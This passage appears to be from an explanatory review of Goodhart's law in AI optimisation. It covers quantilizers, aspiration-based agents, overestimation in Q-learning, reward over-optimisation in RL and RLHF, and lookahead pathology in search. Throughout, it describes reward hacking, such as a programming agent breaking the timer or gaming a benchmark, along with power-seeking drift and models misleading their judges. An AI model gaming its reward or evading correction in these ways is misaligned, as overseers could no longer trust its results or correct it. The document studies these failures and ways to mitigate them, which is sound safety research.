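Suppose one edit in 10,000 from the base distribution breaks the timer, and these edits have the highest estimates. A maximiser picks one of them every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one only 1 time in 100, because they make up 1 per cent of the edits it keeps. The table shows other values of q, assuming that the estimates follow a normal distribution.

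| q | Average estimate of the chosen edit, in standard deviations above the base average | Chance of breaking the timer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | certain |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the risk by ten but adds less and less to the average estimate. Demski and Garrabrant worry that a designer who keeps lowering q will see better and better results until the agent suddenly fails. Even a moderate q can be too small. In the simulated logarithmic budgets with very large errors, true value fell sharply in the top 5 per cent, the range from which a quantilizer with q = 0.05 chooses.

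Taylor also proved that no other design has a better guarantee if the designer knows only the base distribution's average harm. Suppose a design makes some edit 200 times as often as the engineer would. If that edit causes all the harm, which the designer can't rule out, the design does 200 times as much harm as the engineer. To guarantee at most 100 times the engineer's harm, a design must make no edit more than 100 times as often as the engineer would. A quantilizer gets the highest average estimate within this limit because it makes the top-ranked edits as often as the limit allows.

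A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this proof more important than the general idea of staying close to a trusted policy, which language model developers already apply through the KL penalty. The two methods can give very different protection. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from its base distribution, and a model with the same divergence could break the timer about 57 per cent of the time. This is because the KL divergence averages over everything the model does, while a quantilizer limits the probability of each edit separately.

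One of the proposers of a different design, in a reply on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. The commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler method that is almost as good. The agent draws N edits from its base distribution and makes the one with the highest estimate. It can only make an edit it has drawn, and the chance of drawing edit a in N tries is at most N × D(a), so the expected harm is at most N times that of the base distribution. Drawing 100 edits gives the same bound as q = 0.01, and the average estimate is only slightly lower, at 2.51 standard deviations instead of 2.67. Limiting the search provides the protection, as it does in early stopping, where developers end training before a model has fully exploited its proxy.

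### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee covers a single choice. Suppose an agent makes three edits in a row. The first turns off backups, the second deletes old copies, and the third rewrites the customers' files. Only the combination loses data. Engineers would make each edit one time in ten, independently, so the base distribution loses data 1 time in 1,000. If each edit has the highest estimate at its step, an agent that quantilizes every step with q = 0.1 makes all three every time. Over T steps, the expected harm can be up to (1/q)ᵀ times what it is under the base distribution.

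The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans. With q = 0.1, it then loses the data at most 1 time in 100, but it gives up much of the benefit of searching. For a plan of ten independent steps, choosing from the top tenth at each step raises the total estimate by about 17.5 standard deviations of a single step's estimate, while choosing from the top tenth of complete plans raises it by only about 5.5.

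Choosing step by step is safe if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the others, because the 1/q bound then applies to every step and the harms add up. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of choices under an assumption of this kind and gives an efficient algorithm for it. The assumption fails for the three edits that lose data, as it did for the five that overloaded the memory.

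The base distribution can also be unsafe from the start. METR's agents cheated in six of 24 runs on one task. If a designer used such a model as the base distribution, with q = 0.1, the bound on the probability of cheating would be 2.5, which guarantees nothing. Human engineers may be safer, but if a model predicts with near certainty which edit one engineer will make, the top 1 per cent of its distribution is that same edit, and ranking gains nothing. A designer could restore some variety by modelling many engineers, or one engineer in slightly different circumstances.

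*When to use quantilization* doubts that a designer can assume a small base harm for a fully general, autonomous agent, because even ordinary actions can have far-reaching side effects. The assumption is easier to defend for a programming agent that works on a copy of the program and can access nothing else.

The proof also fails if the estimate leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the engineers' edits make the code 10 points more readable and half make it 10 points less readable. The average harm is zero, but the fastest edits might all come from the second half, and then the quantilizer does 10 points of harm on average. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where the hidden benefit has a known limit, but with a limit of 10 points and q = 0.01, the extended guarantee only limits the average harm to 990 points. If the designer instead knows a limit on the hidden harm but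 not on the benefit, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

An agent that only has to do well enough might build a maximiser to do the work. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. That condition may not hold for programming, where engineers routinely hand problems to optimising software. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that a quantilizer asked to design its successor would build another quantilizer, a property called *tiling*.

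Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the real aim was to stay up and move forward. In another, a pinball game, a player could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the real aim than reward-maximising agents, which exploited the flaws.

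Quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. Only the one with q = 0.01 clearly beat it, and only on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers were only approximate, since they had to learn from samples. The pinball data had just 380 games, so the top 1 per cent would give only about four games to learn from.

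### Aiming for a level

A quantilizer still prefers higher estimates. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that aim for a specified level instead. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe such a goal as an *aspiration set*, a range of acceptable expected results. In their example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. An agent that can do this has no reason to buy more fruit or keep looking for a lower price.

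Suppose the company wants an expected saving of 20 seconds. For each possible action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected total it could still reach afterwards. It then picks any action. If 20 lies within that action's range, the agent takes the action and keeps aiming for 20. If the range starts at 30, the agent also finds a counteracting action, say one with a range that ends at 15. It then takes the first action with probability one third and the second with probability two thirds, which gives an expected total of 20.

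After every action, the agent sets a new aspiration that it can still achieve from its current state. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total meets the original aspiration whenever that was feasible. Their proof assumes that the agent knows the probability of every result and can never return to an earlier state. The proof also covers only the average. In the example, the agent ends up aiming for either 30 or 15 seconds and never for 20. They therefore suggest that the agent could prefer low-variance actions.

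Aiming for a set level rather than the maximum reduces the optimizer's curse but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, true savings averaged 10 seconds, and both the savings and the errors had a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The highest of 1,000 estimates would be about 19.2 seconds, and that edit would really save about 14.6. An agent that needs to save 14 seconds and takes any edit with an estimate of 14 will save only 12 on average. Its shortfall is 2 seconds instead of 4.6. To save 14 seconds on average, it would need an edit with an estimate of 18.

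An aspiration also doesn't stop an agent from reaching its level by extreme means. For example, an edit that makes the timer show a saving of exactly 20 seconds meets the aspiration. But there are usually many ways to reach a moderate level, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest avoiding unnecessary side effects, staying close to a default policy such as one learned from people, and keeping what they call *disordering potential* low.

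Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different courses of action the agent could take. An agent that kept it low would avoid acquiring an administrator's password, because the password would make many more courses of action possible. But the measure also counts harmless possibilities, such as the enormous number of ways the agent could fill an empty text file.

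Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these measures, because the measure would then become a new target with its own flaws. Their agent can instead choose actions at random, giving lower probability to those that score worse on safety. They add that a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way, which is true if harmful ways of reaching the level are rare.

An agent that does not maximise can still tend to keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach either of two other outcomes. A maximiser with a randomly chosen favourite among the three outcomes goes right two thirds of the time, and so does an agent that picks an outcome at random. An agent that aims for a set level of estimated value could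 similarly drift towards states that leave it more options, such as having more computers or being harder to switch off, unless it has a criterion against them.

An agent with a capped reward may still keep running tests to make success ever more certain. Aspirations solve this problem. Dima and colleagues show how to set limits on probabilities instead, such as at least a 95 per cent chance that the program gets faster and at most a 0.1 per cent chance that customers lose data. Once a plan meets both limits, the agent gains nothing from further certainty.

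### Values that steer the search

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that an agent needn't treat its own evaluations as a target. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or make the child care about working hard. In the first case, she must correctly judge every plan the child could think of, including plans meant to fool her. In the second case, the child has no interest in fooling her, so errors in her judgement matter much less.

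Turner describes a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions. Someone who values candy tends to think of getting some when hungry and to reach for it when they see it. They would still value candy if they lacked one of these habits. Their brain may not contain a candy score for them to maximise. Their values guide their search for plans, but they don't search for whatever would stimulate those values most.

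Turner adds that an agent's values also influence what it thinks about next. If an agent wants diamonds and can reflect on its own thinking, it can predict that imagining a clever adversary who misleads it will not produce diamonds, so it has a reason to avoid that line of thought. A programming agent that wanted a fast program could likewise see that breaking the timer would leave the program slow.

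He accepts that ordinary mistakes would remain. For example, he might wrongly reject one of three research directions because he was grumpy when he considered it. He expects such mistakes to be small, because people consider ordinary plans and don't look for ones that would deceive them. Comparing only three options also helps, since the optimizer's curse grows with the number of options.

Thane Ruthenis, another AI safety researcher, replies that a capable planner comes to guide its search by some evaluation anyway. In his account, such an agent has a general-purpose search. To apply it to a problem, the agent must specify what counts as a solution, and the search then looks for something that meets that specification. The agent can include a threshold for success, robustness to surprises, or a limit on mental effort, so it needn't search as hard as possible. Turner distrusts any account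 of motivation that includes finding a maximum or minimum. Ruthenis answers that finding one isn't central to his account, since his original version worked without it.

Turner's own sketch of a planner gives Ruthenis some support. The planner starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time, and adopts the first one that increases the number of diamonds it predicts. It repeats this until it can't find another improvement. This is still a search on an estimate, though a mild one, because the planner considers only the changes that its generator proposes. If the generator proposed stranger changes, the planner would find more plans for which it overestimates the number of diamonds.

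One commenter's interpretation lies between the two positions. A value may respond to a situation by setting up both a search and a method for grading its results. Training teaches the agent to avoid pairs in which the search would predictably find results that the grading method overrates. The agent never maximises its standard for a good pair, because that standard exists only in its habits of setting up pairs. If this is right, the agent's safety depends on whether those habits still work in situations unlike its training.

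Turner's argument is strongest for errors the agent can foresee. An agent can reject a plan if it recognises that its estimate would be too high, provided it cares about what the estimate stands for. But it can't do this with errors it doesn't know about, such as those in the ten edits that used an unfamiliar library. Turner's proposal also needs a training method that produces an agent that cares about what the estimate stands for. He suggests rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, and acknowledges that open questions remain. A model rewarded based on a timer might learn to care about the timer.

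### Recursive Goodhart

Turner's example assumes that the mother knows what working hard is, independently of her own judgement of it. The blogger nostalgebraist questions this kind of assumption. Showing that optimising a proxy gives bad results requires a standard for judging them, and on closer examination that standard has Goodhart problems too. For example, calling Alice's cautious strategy better than Bob's attempt to find the best possible plan because it earns more money treats money as the true goal.

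A commenter objects that a goal can be clear even if nobody can measure it. A charity that aims to reduce the official number of COVID-19 cases could bribe people not to report them, but its donors want fewer actual cases. Others reply that fewer cases is probably also a means to something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society. Following this chain far enough leads to goals that nobody can define well, and some people may have no consistent goal at the end of it. One reply describes a child with $1 in a sweet shop who wants everything and will be unhappy with any purchase.

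Some proxies are still better than others, despite the regress. Running the program on customers' data exposes an edit that returns stored answers for the benchmark, even if speed on that data is also only a proxy for what the company wants. A proxy may therefore be good enough without matching the goal exactly. One commenter recalls admitting to a professor that he passed exams by studying past papers instead of the subject. The professor replied that anyone intelligent enough to cheat on a well-designed exam could have passed it honestly. But even an exam that students can't pass by studying past papers may not stop someone who can change the marks, so whether a proxy is good enough depends on which options the search can reach.

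Other commenters think that an agent can do without an explicit function for its true goal. Bayesian updating, for example, adjusts beliefs in proportion to the evidence and doesn't have to maximise anything. Engineers want a neural network to work well on new data but can only optimise a proxy, so they soften the optimisation, for instance by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. A person can write down a function that roughly describes their preferences and replace it when their preferences change. Another commenter recommends cautious steps with regular feedback, since people can often tell that a result is wrong even when they can't say why.

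The quantilizer's 1/q bound holds for any measure of harm that is never negative. It therefore applies to deaths, lost data and unreadable code all at once, and nobody has to find the last goal in the chain. The designer still has to know that the base distribution does little harm by each of these measures. Engineers can check this only for kinds of harm they have thought of, such as lost data, which they can check by looking at past edits.

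## Experiments on agents trained against a proxy

When an agent learns to play a game, researchers can compare its value estimates with the score it later earns. They have found that some learning methods produce inflated estimates, even when the reward is exactly right and never changes.

### How Q-learning inflates its estimates

*Q-learning* is a reinforcement learning method that stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the total future reward, discounted for delay, if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. When the agent takes the action, receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

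r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.

Taking the maximum introduces the optimizer's curse, so this target tends to be too high. The agent then trains its estimate for the previous state on the inflated target, and uses that estimate to train the one before it.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of this effect. Suppose there are m next actions, all equally good, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −e and e. The highest estimate is then too high by e(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, so each update has an average upward bias of

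γe(m − 1)/(m + 1).

The bias is smaller if the actions differ in value, and it disappears if the best action's value exceeds all the others by more than 2e. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves.

Suppose the programming agent uses Q-learning with γ = 0.99, always has five equally good edits to choose from, and misjudges each by up to 3 seconds. One update inflates its estimate by 1.98 seconds on average. The next update starts from an inflated figure and adds another 1.98 seconds. If this happens in every state and the work never ends, the estimates level off at 1.98/(1 − 0.99) = 198 seconds too high.

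An agent that overestimated every action by the same 198 seconds would still choose well, but inflation does harm when it changes the order of the estimates. Thrun and Schwartz considered an agent that earns a reward of 1 only when it reaches a goal. Because of discounting, its estimates should rise as it gets closer. If inflation cancels this difference, the agent can't tell whether a move brings it closer. They calculated that, with five actions and a path of 60 steps, learning should be expected to fail if e exceeds 0.0094, which is less than 1 per cent of the reward. That figure assumes the largest possible bias.

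They also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle to a goal. They tried several methods of storing the value estimates, and even with the best one, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98, the highest they tried. With one of the weaker methods, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1. Limiting an agent's reward therefore doesn't limit its estimates of that reward.

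### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Two decades later, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, looked for this effect in DQN, a form of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. They tested it on 49 Atari games, a favourable setting for accurate estimates because the games had no randomness and the network was flexible enough to fit complicated values. They also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

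"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared the DQN agent's value estimates with the rewards it earned in 49 Atari games. The researchers averaged the estimates over periods of 125,000 steps during training, then ran the best agent from that training and added up the discounted rewards it received. The estimates were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they grew so much that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as its estimates rose.

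The errors don't have to be random or independent to cause this. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values average zero across the actions with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With five equally good edits and a root-mean-square error of 2 seconds, the overestimate is at least 1 second.

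Their remedy was *double estimation*, which van Hasselt had introduced in 2010. The agent keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experience. It uses one set to pick the next action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the agent picks an action because the first set happens to overestimate it, the second set probably doesn't share that error.

Van Hasselt and colleagues used a version that needs less computation, Double DQN, in which an older copy of the same network supplies the value. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, the median across the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7. The score in Asterix rose from about 6,000 to 15,150. Since they changed only the update rule, these gains are good evidence that overestimation had been harming the agent. The change didn't help in every game, however. The score in Centipede fell from about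 8,300 to 4,100, and the original DQN already played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating future rewards.

Double DQN uses an older copy of its network to value the actions the current network picks, but the two share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. They instead trained two value functions, each using the other to value the actions it picked. This reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved performance in 47 and raised the aggregate score by 31 per cent.

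Separating the two value functions more completely lowered the estimates but didn't make the agent play better, so low overestimation is an imperfect proxy for good play. In the standard design, the two functions shared most of one network. With completely separate networks, the agent often underestimated its future reward, and its gain over Double DQN fell to 23 per cent. In tests on 11 games, performance dropped substantially when the researchers also gave each network its own half of the stored experience.

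A designer could apply the same idea to a language-model agent by having one model choose a plan and another estimate its value. The Atari results suggest that this would help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and that making them different enough may make them less capable.

### When the reward is itself a proxy

The Atari researchers treated the game's score as the goal, so their experiments measured the gap between an agent's value estimates and its objective. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the gap between the objective and the goal. They used four kinds of small simulated environment:

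- Square grids with sides of 2 to 14 squares, in which the agent moves or waits and two opposite corners end the task.
- Grids with sides of 2 to 9 squares and a cliff along the bottom, where an agent next to the edge has an even chance of slipping.
- Environments with 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions, in which the researchers drew the effects of each action at random.
- Branching trees 2 to 9 levels deep, where half of the endpoints finish the task and the rest lead back to the start.

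For each environment they drew two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁, and treated R₀ as the true reward. They then made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions:

R = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, with t between 0 and 1.

When t is small, the proxy is close to the true reward. To measure the distance, Karwowski and colleagues wrote each reward function as a list of numbers, removed the parts that can't affect how policies rank, and took the angle between the two vectors. An angle of zero means the proxy and the true reward rank every policy in the same order.

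They optimised each proxy with increasing strength, from an agent that acts at random to one that follows the best policy for the proxy. For the levels in between, they either gave the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably or had it choose actions at random, with higher-value actions more likely. Both methods calculated the values almost exactly, so errors of the kind that affected DQN had almost no effect.

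The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. Karwowski and colleagues wrote the true reward themselves, so they could be sure that each drop was real and not a judging error. The percentage can't be used to estimate how often real projects go wrong, because it depends on the environments and rewards they sampled. Their proxies were random mixtures, whereas a real benchmark tends to omit particular things, such as readability. Their agents also had no way to tamper with the measurement.

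### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is then the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the reward function. The possible frequencies form a flat-sided shape, because the agent can't do everything at once. An optimiser moves through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it reaches a side, it has to move along that side, which can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

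As a simpler case, suppose the programming agent has six hours. A real improvement takes two hours, and an edit that helps only on the benchmark takes one. Either kind adds 1 to the benchmark score, but the true reward counts only real improvements. An optimiser that follows the steepest direction, and ignores the time limit until it reaches it, adds both kinds in equal numbers. At two of each, it has used all six hours, and the score is 4 and the true reward 2. It can then raise the score only by replacing a real improvement with two benchmark-only edits. After doing this twice, it has six benchmark-only edits, a score of 6 and a true reward of 0.

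If real improvements instead take one hour and benchmark-only edits take two, the optimiser again reaches two of each, but then raises the score by replacing benchmark-only edits with real improvements. It ends with six real improvements, and the score and true reward are both 6. The proxy is the same in both cases, so whether optimising it does harm depends on the limits on what the agent can do as well as on how closely the proxy resembles the goal.

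A drop is less likely when the angle between the rewards is small. It becomes more likely as optimisation continues, because each new side forces the optimiser further from its original direction.

Papers differ on when such a result counts as a failure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly reduces the true reward. In the first case, that regime starts at two edits of each kind. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a definition of reward hacking that compares the optimised policy with a trusted reference policy. If the reference made two edits of each kind, the final result would meet both definitions. If it made no edits, the final true reward of 0 would be no worse than the reference's, so the result would be over-optimisation but not reward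 hacking.

### Stopping early

If an optimiser stopped at the first harmful turn, it would keep the gains it had made. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for this that doesn't require the true reward, only an upper limit θ on its angle from the proxy. As optimisation proceeds, the designer divides each gain in proxy reward by the distance between the old and new policies, measured in their action frequencies. Optimisation stops when this ratio falls below

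‖R‖ sin θ,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector. Below that level, the next step would reduce at least one possible true reward within the angle θ.

In the example with 6 hours, the proxy gives each kind of edit a weight of 1, so its length is √2 (about 1.41). The true reward counts only one kind, so it lies at 45 degrees to the proxy and the threshold is 1. The ratio is 1.41 until the time runs out and about 0.45 afterwards, so the rule stops the optimiser at two edits of each kind. If real improvements take two hours, stopping there keeps the true reward at 2 when it would otherwise have fallen to 0. If they take one hour, the ratio is the same, so the rule still stops there, although the true reward would have risen to 6.

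In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop in true reward. It also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of that reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, and the loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding over-optimisation is essential, since maximising the proxy can earn more true reward.

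The rule also depends on a good value for θ. If the designer sets θ too low, the agent may over-optimise as badly as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy. In a large environment, the designer would also have to estimate the action frequencies by running the agent many times, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy estimates.

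"Robust Optimization" describes an alternative that penalises a policy for departing from the reference policy's pattern of states and actions. The designer needs to know how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. The weaker the correlation, the closer the trained policy should stay to the reference policy. This method gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Like early stopping, it requires the designer to know how good the proxy is rather than to know the goal itself, which may be easier but still takes work.

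### Bounded rewards in language-model training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether a bound reduces over-optimisation when the reward comes from a learned model. A reward model gives a response the score r. Instead of training the language model on r directly, they used

1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of a response from the same language model before reinforcement learning. This reward is 0.5 if the two responses score equally, 0.88 if the new one is 2 points ahead and 0.98 if it is 4 points ahead. It never exceeds 1. It also equals the probability, according to the reward model, that the new response is the better one, so Fu and colleagues call the method Preference as Reward, or PAR.

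With a single reference response, PAR leaves the order of responses to a question unchanged, so a nonsensical response that had the highest score still gets the highest reward. But PAR limits how much an extreme score can increase the reward. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and its scores start equal to the reference scores. Without a bound, raising one score by 100 points increases the average reward as much as raising every score by 1 point. With PAR, raising one score by 100 points adds only 0.005 to the average reward, while raising every score by 1 point adds 0.23. The bound therefore removes most of the incentive to produce the rare, hugely overrated outputs that Kwa and colleagues analysed.

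Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other methods and with no treatment. They trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it after one pass through about 33,000 examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for response length. A rate of 50 per cent means no change in quality.

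| Treatment of the reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0 |
| Standardise by the running average and standard deviation | 0.03 |
| Penalise the reward model during its training (regularisation) | 0.0 |
| Separate quality from length in the reward model | 0.0 |
| Logarithm of a similar curve, with an upper limit but no lower one | 47.6 |
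| Average the parameters of several reward models | 60.7 |
| Rescale by the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

Without treatment, the reward kept rising while the responses became almost worthless. In a similar run on another dataset, a user asked the model to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and it praised the Caribbean's beaches and resorts at length instead.

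The two best methods kept every reward between 0 and 1. Clipping failed completely, probably because its range moved with the running average. As the model found responses with higher scores, the upper limit rose too. When Fu and colleagues fixed the upper limit, clipping reduced over-optimisation. They also extended training to a second pass for the three best methods. The win rate stayed high with PAR but declined with the other two.

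Some of the reward model's errors remained exploitable under PAR. When the model's preference for a response exceeded about 0.8, it no longer tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts well. A response reaches that level by scoring only 1.4 points above its reference, and under PAR it can still earn up to 0.2 more reward by scoring higher. In a run with a larger model, Llama3.1-8B, and a different training algorithm, GRPO, the win rate without PAR fell from about 68 to 52 per cent while the reward rose. PAR reduced the fall, but the win rate still ended near 62 per cent.

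The choice of algorithm matters because PPO trains a *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's estimates unstable, and Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to preventing this. GRPO has no critic, and it divides each reward by the spread of rewards within a group of responses, so small differences near the upper limit can become large again. Training of another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was stable without PAR and ended slightly better under GRPO, at 84 per cent against 81.

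PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint from a training run. Its main benefit was to keep quality high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training.

Nobody knows the true reward in these experiments, so the win rates depend on the judge. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons from a run with PAR, which GPT-5-nano had judged automatically. The researchers' judgments gave win rates of 70 and 71.5 per cent, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5, and each researcher agreed with it on about three quarters of the individual comparisons. This supports the overall ranking in that run. It is weaker evidence about a model that has learned to exploit its reward, since such a model may produce responses that mislead the judge as well.

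### A capped reward that an agent can trigger

An agent may also be able to produce a bounded reward without solving the task. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* using DoorKey, a small grid environment where an agent must use a key to get through a door. The agent had simulated needs that built up over time, and it earned extra reward for relieving them. Metoyer then added an easy action that reset the needs directly. Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second environment, the number of successful runs fell from 20 out of 20 to none.

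The agents rarely learned to solve the task, even though the reward favoured solving it over resetting. The total reward for relieving needs was capped, and Metoyer calculated that solving the task earned more than the cap in every layout sampled. One plausible reason for the failure is that an agent finds an action that gives an immediate reward long before it finds a route through a locked door. Similarly, the theorem that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn one of them.

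The extra reward could make agents worse at the task. In one set of DoorKey runs, agents with only the task reward solved the task 11 times out of 20, while agents that also had the resettable reward solved it once. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each use of the reset action restored task performance in every run. Metoyer could set this penalty because the experiment had introduced the reset action deliberately.

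## Experiments on search guided by a learned score

Training changes an agent's estimates while the agent acts on them, so it is hard to separate the effects of search from those of learning. Some researchers have separated them by keeping the score fixed and changing only the amount of search.

### Looking further ahead in games

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end, so it looks a certain number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with an *evaluation function*, and works backwards using *minimax*, taking the highest available value at its own turns and the lowest at its opponent's. Around 1980, almost everyone who worked on such programs believed that looking further ahead led to better moves.

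Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that in an infinite class of games, the chance of choosing a winning move approaches that of a random choice as the search gets deeper, unless the search reaches the end of the game. The proof assumes that the evaluation function makes independent errors on different positions. Each step back up the tree takes a maximum or minimum of unreliable values, and after many steps all the available moves tend to have the same value, so the program can no longer tell them apart. This differs from the optimizer's curse, which makes a program overrate the move it chooses.

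He later found the effect in a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. Each square of a board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. The evaluation function counts the 1s on the board.

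For comparison, Nau built a second game in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982). It has the same moves and evaluation function, but its positions change in strength gradually. He gave every move a value of +1 or −1 at random, and a final square holds a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. The table shows how often a program picks the right move when 14 moves remain and only one of its two options wins. Nau calculated the figures for Pearl's game and estimated the others from 3,200 simulated games.

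| Moves searched ahead | Pearl's game: right move (%) | Gradual game: right move (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1 | 87.7 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 91.8 |
| 6 | 57.0 | 94.6 |
| 9 | 55.6 | 96.6 |
| 12 | 50.1 | 98.1 |

In Pearl's game, a program that looks 12 moves ahead does no better than chance. At that depth, its evaluation function scores boards of only four squares. A program that has to choose between two such boards picks the winning one 95 per cent of the time, so the evaluation function does not explain the poor play. Searching one move deeper would make every decision correct.

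In the gradual game, nearby positions in the tree tend to be all strong or all weak, so one misjudged position matters less. Nau suggests that chess is more like this game, because a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. He notes that the best chess programs of the time searched as deeply as possible, even if that meant using a faster and less accurate evaluation function.

Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, first presented in 1985, ran a program with two evaluation functions. One recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, and the other recognised them at various levels. Deeper search made play worse only with the first. Chess programs also benefit from finding some wins early, because a program that sees a forced checkmate three moves away doesn't need an estimate for it.

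In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where looking further ahead was counterproductive, even in chess. These occurred in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. The effect was strongest in games with many moves to choose from, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values.

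Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to play Go, can have the same problem. It values a move by averaging the results of the lines it has tried after that move. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proved that more search can make its choices worse even with a perfect evaluation function, in which case the fault must lie in how the program combines its scores. Their proof covers games where every wrong move loses, and programs that explore very widely. This is an extreme case, since a search of 1,000 positions with values between −1 and 1 would need an exploration setting of at least 8,500. They also found the problem in experiments on a range of invented games.

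### The empty translation

A neural translation model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and a translation's score is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Translation systems usually look for a high-scoring translation with *beam search*, which extends a fixed number of partial translations by every possible token, keeps the highest-scoring results, and repeats.

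Beam search can miss the translation with the highest score. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that always finds it. Adding a token can only lower a translation's score, so their program could drop any partial translation that already scored below the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality by BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

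| Search | Missed the best-scored translation (%) | Empty translations (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 partial translation | 73.6 | 0 | 29.3 |
| Keep 10 partial translations | 57.7 | 0 | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0 | 51.8 | 2.1 |

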